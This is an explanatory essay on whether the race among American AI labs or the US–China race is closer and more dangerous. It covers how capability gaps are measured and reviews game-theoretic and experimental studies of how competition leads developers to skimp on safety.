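# Which AI race is closer and more dangerous: American labs against each other, or the United States against China?

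## What are the two AI races, and how is the distance between competitors measured?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). These systems learn from enormous amounts of text, code and images, and can write software, work on mathematics and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date is called the frontier. A handful of American developers are in a commercial race with each other to advance it, while the United States is in a national race with China. Mathematical models of technology races predict that competitors skimp on safety as their rivals catch up, so the danger of each race depends partly on the distance between competitors, which is hard to measure.

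### The competitors and their prizes

Five developers lead the American contest: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; xAI, which makes Grok and which Elon Musk merged into his rocket company, SpaceX; and Meta, which makes the Muse models. They compete for customers and for the capital to serve them. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over twelve months) reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. In November the company sold shares to the public for the first time. That sale and a private placement together raised $119.5 billion, according to the final count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

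Much of that money goes back into the race. Anthropic spent just under $9 billion on computing power and the facilities behind it between January and June 2026, almost four times as much as in the same months of 2025, Prothom Alo reports. OpenAI is seeking money from the same investors and has recently had more trouble raising it. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that in September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but on 1 December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors were comparing its latest quarterly operating loss, about $13.5 billion, with Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI's own stock listing has been delayed from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

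Sales figures are a poor guide to who is ahead, even commercially, because the companies count revenue differently. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales through cloud marketplaces, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax and StepFun. Most of their leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run them. These companies also compete with each other for capital. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot and DeepSeek are preparing to list in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

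The Chinese state takes part in the AI race as an investor. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, while a state-backed AI fund got voting rights and no lock-up. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that state capital supplied more than a fifth of the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion).

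Countries broadly hope to win economic and military advantage, though no one publishes quarterly figures for either. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues from a trend in software engineering, where the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. Six doublings in two years would take models from tasks of one working day to tasks of about three months, and nine doublings in three years would take them to tasks of about two years. scaling01 reasons that whoever controls superhuman programmers holds a large strategic advantage, even if the trend never spreads beyond code. The argument depends entirely on the trend continuing, but it explains why governments care about a lead that customers might barely notice.

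The commercial race is part of the national one. Anthropic has to watch for new releases from both OpenAI and Moonshot, and The Straits Times counts DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun among Anthropic's direct competitors. For Washington, the American position is that of whichever American lab is ahead. But xAI and Meta, which trail the leading American labs, are already level with their Chinese competition. In scores of 1 September 2026 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, their best models were below Moonshot's Kimi K3 by less than the margin of error.

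### Looking back and looking forward

scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between two developers. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability.

Suppose a leader's model scored 150 points on 1 January, a follower first matches that score on 1 July, and both developers improve by 14 points a year. The backward-looking gap on 1 July is six months. If the leader has kept to that pace, it now scores 157, and the follower needs six months to make up the 7 points, so the forward-looking gap is also six months. If the leader instead releases a model on 1 July that scores 161, the backward-looking gap is still six months, because it depends only on when the leader reached 150. But the follower now has 11 points to make up, so the forward-looking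 gap is more than nine months.

So a leader's newest model does not count toward the backward-looking gap until the follower gets near it. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than anything on the market. In scaling01's calculation, it lengthened the forward-looking gap to China but did not change the backward-looking one. The reverse can happen when a leader stalls and the follower gets closer.

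Most published figures are backward-looking because forward-looking ones are forecasts that require assumptions about the follower's computing power, talent and future pace. But a leader deciding whether it can risk a delay needs a forward-looking figure.

### Releases come in steps

Developers improve their models continuously but release them every few weeks or months, so the capability the public can see rises in steps. A follower's new model almost always falls between two of the leader's releases in capability, and the analyst has to choose the date from which to measure the lag.

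DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, makes a convenient case. In Epoch AI's scores it has 139.7 points, which puts it between two OpenAI models, o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). The same release then yields four different backward-looking gaps:

| Where the clock starts | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the nearest weaker American model, o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months |
| Release of the nearest stronger American model, o1 | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
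| Straight line between the two | about 31 October 2024 | 2.7 months |
| Epoch AI's fitted trend line for the frontier | about 14 November 2024 | 2.2 months |

The true gap lies between the estimates from the two releases. Measuring from the release of the weaker model, o1-mini, overestimates the gap because R1 was better, while measuring from the release of the stronger model underestimates it. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they reduce the effect of chance in release dates, and comparing two of them also shows whether a gap is growing. However, the result depends on the type of curve used, and the fit can hide a real break in the trend.

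Sources measure the gap differently, which explains some of the disagreement over figures. Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison of the two countries appears to count from the release of the American model that the Chinese one has matched, which gives the longest estimate in the range. A Chinese model first overtook GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI recorded a gap of 14 months. It treats two models within one point of each other as equal. On any such measure, the gap also grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release makes China look closer than one made just before it.

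### One score from many tests

Measuring the distance between competitors requires a common scale. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to three years. A comparison over several years therefore has to link old tests to new ones.

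Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. It borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

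When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose capability is near its difficulty but is nearly useless for models far from it, while WeirdML separates models weakly over a wider range.

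Epoch AI then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. Results from models that took several of the same tests link the scores. Nobody sets the difficulties or weights by hand, and the calculation leaves out computing power and release dates. A scale with dates built into it would be no use for measuring time. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and places everything else relative to them. Google DeepMind, a competitor in the race, funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), though the index itself belongs to Epoch AI (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

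### From points to months

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, a one-point gap equals a little under a month of progress (12 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.86), a two-point gap about 1.7 months, a five-point gap about 4.3 months and a ten-point gap about 8.6 months.

The rate varies by period. Models without such reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace two points would equal four months. The rate also describes the leaders, so estimating how long a follower will take to make up a deficit requires the follower's own rate, which differs between labs. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year and Anthropic by 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

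The scores are only modestly precise. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June 2026, has the highest score in Epoch AI's September data, at 162.5 points. Its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to more than five months of progress. Comparisons between two models that took the same tests may be more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the two scores share much of the error. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new results. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed GPT-5 by 5.4 points in data that ended in December 2025 and by 3.5 in September 2026, so its measured lag shrank by about a month and a half even though the model hadn't changed.

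A deeper objection is that the points may not be a real unit of anything. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing comes from modelling assumptions, and suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an artefact of measurement. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a score means nothing by itself and that developers can train towards the tests. These problems matter less for gaps in time. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order still puts R1 between o1-mini and o1, with the same two dates on either side. The trend line and the conversion at 14 points a year depend on the spacing between points, so the bracket is safer to use where they disagree with it.

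### Other yardsticks, and models nobody can buy

Human preference ratings, such as Chatbot Arena's, rank models by how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. They give the odds that one model will beat another, but are a poor measure of performance on hard tasks that users can't judge. Composite indices, such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, average selected benchmarks using weights set by hand; scaling01 finds that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of this index, and treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Time horizons, published by the evaluation organisation METR, are the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Compute, the computing power available to train, test and run models, measures an input to the race and also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run.

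These measures can agree on the direction of a result but differ on its size. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic studies trail the frontier, repeated its tests with Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index in place of ECI, and two of its main results kept their direction. But scaling01's backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 in July 2026 was more than three times as large on ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index.

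None of the public scales covers models that developers keep to themselves, and the best released model can be months behind the best unreleased one. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and three and a half months before Fable 5 went on general release. If American labs hold back more than Chinese ones, whether for safety testing or for fear of regulators, then gaps between released models understate the American lead. scaling01 takes this view and suspects that longer safety testing alone could add a month. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about those.

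## Why would a closer race make developers cut corners?

A lead of one month or nine months matters for safety only if it changes how developers behave. The usual account of how it might do so is a short mathematical model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI, each able to save time by skipping precautions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and economists and philosophers still build on it and dispute it.

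### The rules of the model

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI counts, so a reckless team that comes second does no harm.

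A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, so a follower can erase a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of full safety. If all the safety work a developer could skip would delay it by ten months, a one-month lead is a lead of 0.1.

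### Why the leader's safety settles at D/e

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader has chosen safety s, so its score is c − s. The runner-up has capability c − D. To win with its own safety level t, it needs

(c − D) − t > c − s, which means t < s − D.

The safest way to overtake is therefore with safety just under s − D, and since a safe win is worth 1, overtaking is worth about s − D. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. Overtaking pays only if

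s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader prefers more safety, since its payoff from winning is its safety level, s. But if s is above D/e, the runner-up does better by undercutting it. So when D is less than e, the leader settles at D/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − D/e. Otherwise, it chooses full safety. (When e is below 1, somewhat lower levels of safety can also be stable, but both teams are worse off at them.) Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the other.

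| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the top row, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up. If the leader starts at full safety, the runner-up can win with safety just under 0.9, so it cuts, and the leader has to cut in turn. This stops only when the leader's safety is down to 0.1, because the runner-up would then have to drop every precaution to win, making disaster certain. With enmity of 0.2, the cutting stops much sooner, when the leader's safety is 0.5. The runner-up could then overtake with safety of 0.4, but staying behind is also worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

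The size of a lead matters only relative to enmity, meaning how much the competitors mind losing. A lead of 0.1 with enmity of one seventh is exactly as dangerous as a lead of 0.7 with enmity of 1. So one race can be seven times as close as another and no riskier, if its competitors mind losing one seventh as much.

### What enmity measures

In the model, enmity means how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with disaster, rather than hatred of the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a firm with enmity of 0.4, which regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster. Even if the rival were certain to win safely, this firm would rather win itself as long as its own risk of disaster was below 40%.

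Enmity rises with how much the winner takes and falls with how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate variables in a model of rival states. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all), and the harm from a disaster, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win. If a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C, then enmity in Armstrong's sense is W/(1 + C).

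Competing firms can therefore have higher enmity than hostile states, even if the firms bear each other no ill will. If disaster would mean only the end of a company's profits, and its market is winner-takes-all, its C is 0 and its enmity is 1. A government in an equally lopsided contest has an enmity of only 0.2 if it thinks disaster would be four times as bad as victory would be good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that firms are like the company in this example, and remarks that firms would hold back more readily if they took losses to society into account.

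States may not weigh disaster that heavily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a passage in which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Accepting that risk implies enmity of at least 0.1. Anyone who meant the slogan literally would prefer disaster to a rival's triumph, which implies enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

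They also give every team the same enmity. But the derivation above uses only the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to gamble. If teams differ in enmity, how careful the leader is depends on how much the follower would mind losing, or how much the leader thinks it would. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they cite research that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to sources associated with the United States. If they are right, an American team that is ahead and assumes the worst about China is cutting safety needlessly, and may provoke the race it fears. But their evidence is mostly China's public statements and behaviour, which would look much the same if China had a secret programme.

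Competitors can lower enmity without changing the distance between them. Bova and colleagues study a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the promise is binding, the winner keeps less and the losers have less to fear. For example, two firms with enmity of 0.5 might each pledge half of those profits to causes that both rate at 20% on a scale from 0% (a perfect cause) to 100% (disaster). Under the paper's formula, the pledge would lower their effective enmity to 0.28. With a lead of 0.1, the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 64%.

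### More teams, and more knowledge

To compare whole races and not just particular gaps between teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is high, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. When μ is near 0, the team that skips the most precautions wins, so no team takes any.

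The teams' choices also depend on what they know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The expected loss from the cut is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The table has the other two formulas, each capped at 1, and the risks they imply for three races.

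| What teams know | Winner's safety | 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Own capability only | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | D/e | 42% | 67% | 35% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. The top two teams also tend to be closer together, with an average gap of μ/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five when μ is 2. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

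Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of competitors in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they have no idea where they stand. A small cut in safety only slightly improves such a team's chance of winning, and it puts at risk a victory the team might have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose, and a runner-up that knows it is just behind knows exactly how much safety to give up to win. With public knowledge, teams can also see when a lead is comfortable, which makes some races safer, but safety can't go above 1, so a very large lead does nothing to offset the danger of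 narrow ones. Public knowledge can still be safer than partial knowledge. In the last column of the table, enmity is so low that most leads are comfortable, and the race is much safer when everyone can see them.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Public test scores have since given every lab a fair idea of where it stands, which moves the race towards the bottom row of the table. Some uncertainty remains because labs also have unreleased models.

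Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers labs that know each other's methods as well as each other's positions, because they publish every finding about capabilities as soon as they make it. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no contest, and the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan concedes that real publication falls well short of this, because it comes late, leaves things out, and reaches foreign rivals too.

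### One winner and a fixed prize

Armstrong's race has a single winner and a prize of fixed size. Both assumptions fit commercial competition badly, because several American labs sell competing models at once and a lab in second place still has customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes this better, with a race that lasts for many rounds and developers who share the market in each round in proportion to their speed. Fudenberg and Koh also let the market grow. In their model, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but the first effect is stronger, so both firms' profits rise when both advance.

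When second place is worth something, enmity is lower, so developers have less reason to cut corners however far apart they are. But labs that share a market will still compete if they believe one of them will eventually dominate it. Competition can also erode the gains from winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

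A race between countries seems more likely to have a single winner, since the prize might be military dominance, but Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erode any lead. Even if these sceptics are right, governments may still believe there will be a single winner, and that belief is enough to make them hurry. A state that expects to lose could also attack its rival's data centres, which a firm can't do. A wide gap between countries might therefore bring a danger of war that the model's formula, D/e, doesn't include.

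### Safety that only slows

In the model, precautions take time and don't benefit the developer until the race is over. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need some kinds of safety just to make a system work in the real world. This applies especially to companies, because a coding agent that deletes its customers' files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* adds a chance that customers discover a developer's disregard for safety and stop buying, which leaves the developer with nothing for that round.

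Commercial developers can also gain by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage leads firms to release too early, but that firms may instead hold back and learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. How far these pressures protect the public depends on what customers can see. Customers notice deleted files but are unlikely to notice that a developer skipped a test for whether its model would help make a biological weapon. The assumption that safety work only slows developers down therefore still fits precautions against the worst outcomes fairly well.

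It also fits national rivalry better, since a government has no customers who can leave. But it assumes that each country chooses a level of safety, when Chinese and American companies make most of those choices and each government can influence them only through rules, money and pressure. American labs competing with each other could therefore cut safety far more than the gap between the United States and China requires.

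Delay can also be a precaution in itself. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about how to control each new capability by the time it reaches it. But slower development isn't always safer, because if the danger comes from using powerful systems rather than training new ones, a slower lab is also exposed to it for longer.

### A disaster that hits everyone equally

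Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the developer that skipped the precautions. That is closer to the truth for everyday commercial failures, such as a data leak or an embarrassing product, and it gives each company its own reason to be careful. The assumption that everyone loses fits loss of control, in a commercial or a national race. Bova and colleagues point out that it would also fit a smaller accident if governments responded by banning the technology, because every developer would lose its business.

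But each competitor may count only its own share of a disaster that would hit them all. Gan models three labs, any of which can cause a catastrophe that destroys what all three have at stake. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier, but weighs only the loss to its own stake. Gan calls this the hazard externality and separates it from the contest for the prize. In the main example, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1%. Removing the contest but leaving the hazard externality closes more than 90% of the gap between the two risks.

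That last figure falls to 65% if Gan averages over the two possible orders of removing the contest and the externality, and to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is also lowered from 75% to 25%. More importantly, Gan has no measurement of how strongly labs respond to the prize. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever would make them do so. The contest looks powerful partly because it is set to account for all the research that the other forces in the model don't explain.

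### A race run once

Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, and then the race is over. This assumption fits commercial competition worst, because labs release one model after another and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk disaster, and the risk grows with the gap.

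Whether firms race depends on how large the risk is compared with the profits a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow down together, each loses some growth but is spared some damage from its rival, so the net loss is fairly small. A firm that slows down alone loses growth without that benefit. Below a lower threshold of relative risk, the firms always race. Above a higher one, slowing down makes sense even against a rival that never does. In between, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, but it would do better than either if both firms slowed down.

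In this model, knowing what a rival is doing helps sustain restraint, whereas in Armstrong's model it encourages cutting corners. Restraint survives in the middle region because a firm that breaks it starts a race as soon as its rival finds out. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats has time to build a lead first, and if the delay is long enough, restraint collapses unless the risk is very high. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview showed that such delays happen. Both results can be true, since learning that a rival is just ahead may tempt a developer to cut corners, while being able to check that a rival has slowed down makes it easier to slow down too.

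Modeling the race between countries as a single contest is reasonable if superintelligence really would settle it for good, but not if they will be competing and negotiating for decades. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues also have each state decide once, but the choice is between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, rather than how much safety to adopt. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, both states race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than disaster, but both pause if they fear disaster enough. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause possible under a wider range of conditions.

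The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But it finds, as Armstrong does, that being level is dangerous. It also finds a case that the formula D/e would not capture, in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause but the country behind races.

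## Can falling behind be more dangerous than being close?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower takes safety risks only if they could win it the race, so a wide enough gap protects everyone. But a competitor that is losing has less to protect, which might make it more reckless. A wide gap could also make the leader less willing to slow down, because it would be giving up a more valuable lead.

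### An experiment with a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 471 people recruited online were paired to play for money. The 340 who finished were mostly young adults, and more than 40% came from South Africa. Each player acted as a company. In every round, both players in a pair chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

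Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the game without hurting its rival. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

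The payoffs imply these expected earnings, in units, for someone who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60% and 90%, constant recklessness loses money against a careful rival but makes money against a reckless one, so copying the rival makes sense. Winning also takes only a small lead. In the 90% group, a player who made one Unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who made none would win with a 10% risk of a setback and earn about 99 units on average. A player who is slightly ahead therefore has little reason to take more risks, while one who is slightly behind gets almost nothing without catching up. The rules alone could produce the pattern in the paper's title, even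 among players with no particular fear of losing.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, also did not predict how they played.

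The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Some of this effect may come from pairs that were reckless throughout. The analysis planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the ratio is only about 1.3 for a player whose own last move was Safe, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). In a broadly similar regression without those baselines, the ratio is 1.9.

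The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. Someone with an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level would do so 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out what players did in the first round. When a player had just played Unsafe and the rival had played Safe, being further ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. One problem is that Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many of the habitual risk-takers. Giving some players a head start at random would separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of habit, but the experiment didn't do this. The paper acknowledges that the search for these patterns began only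 after the planned tests had failed, and that the associations may not be causal.

Strangers playing for a few pounds are very different from a company with a board, regulators and thousands of staff. More important for catastrophic risk, the game has no disaster that harms every player. A losing player can take any risk with nothing to lose, whereas a lab that causes a catastrophe suffers from it too, wherever it stands in the race. The experiment is therefore a much better model of a company risking a recall of its own product than of one risking everyone's safety. It also had no group playing without a rival, so it can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition itself.

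### A short race and a long one

*To regulate or not*, an earlier paper by Han and three other co-authors, simulates a similar race in a population of 100 developers, who compete in pairs and copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some are always careful, some are always reckless, and some start carefully and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Developers earn money in every round, and the winner gets a large prize at the end.

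When the race is short, the final prize is worth so much more than the rounds that they can be ignored. Let s be how many times faster reckless development is, and p the chance that a reckless developer loses everything. Two careful developers get half a prize each. Two reckless ones also get half each, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so in the same amount of time they earn (1 − p)s/2. Everyone is better off being careful if

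1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

But a careful developer gets none of the prize against a reckless one, which takes all of it and earns (1 − p)s. Adding together the results against one careful rival and one reckless rival, carefulness earns 1/2 and recklessness earns (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2. Carefulness therefore spreads only if

1/2 > 3(1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If reckless development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, everyone would do better if all were careful, but recklessness takes over. Below 33%, recklessness takes over and is also better for the developers as a group. Developers who copy their rivals don't change this result, because in a short race they respond too late to win. Adding more teams makes matters worse, because a single reckless team can beat all the careful ones. In races with many teams,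 carefulness no longer spreads on its own at any level of risk.

In a long race, earnings from the rounds matter more than the prize. With a 60% chance of losing everything, reckless developers take over in a short race, but careful developers and copiers take over in a long one. A long race can also produce too much caution, because carefulness spreads even when the risk is low enough that developers would earn more if they were all reckless.

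Nobody starts ahead in this model, so it doesn't directly compare a narrow gap with a wide one. But it implies that the effect of a gap can depend on how long competitors expect the race to last. A follower that earns money every round can stay careful and accept being behind. If it instead expects one decisive prize soon, it can't accept that, and it may conclude that even a small deficit will make it lose. American labs that sell a new AI model every few months seem to be in a long race, unless they expect a breakthrough to end it soon.

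### When a leader will wait

Fudenberg and Koh allow one firm to start ahead. In their model, only the more capable firm's technology creates risk, and only when it gets ahead of safety research, so the follower can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

A leader that waits for its rival to catch up earns less as the rival approaches, and the reward comes only once they are level and both keep to the pace of safety research. The larger the lead, the longer the leader has to wait for that reward and the less it is worth today.

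The paper's own example, from the middle range of risk where both racing and restraint are stable, shows how much this matters. Racing earns the leader 0.345 per unit of its current profits. Suppose instead that the leader starts level with safety research and slows to its pace, and that the follower joins in after catching up. Putting different leads into the paper's formulas gives these payoffs:

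| Leader's starting advantage | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Race |

The leader is no longer willing to wait once its advantage reaches about 0.29 units of capability, where a firm working at full speed gains 1 unit per unit of time. The model doesn't specify how many months a unit of time is. A close race can therefore be easier to calm than one with a distant follower, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. The follower also has a reason to hurry besides overtaking the leader, because if it slows down, the leader has to wait longer and may decide not to.

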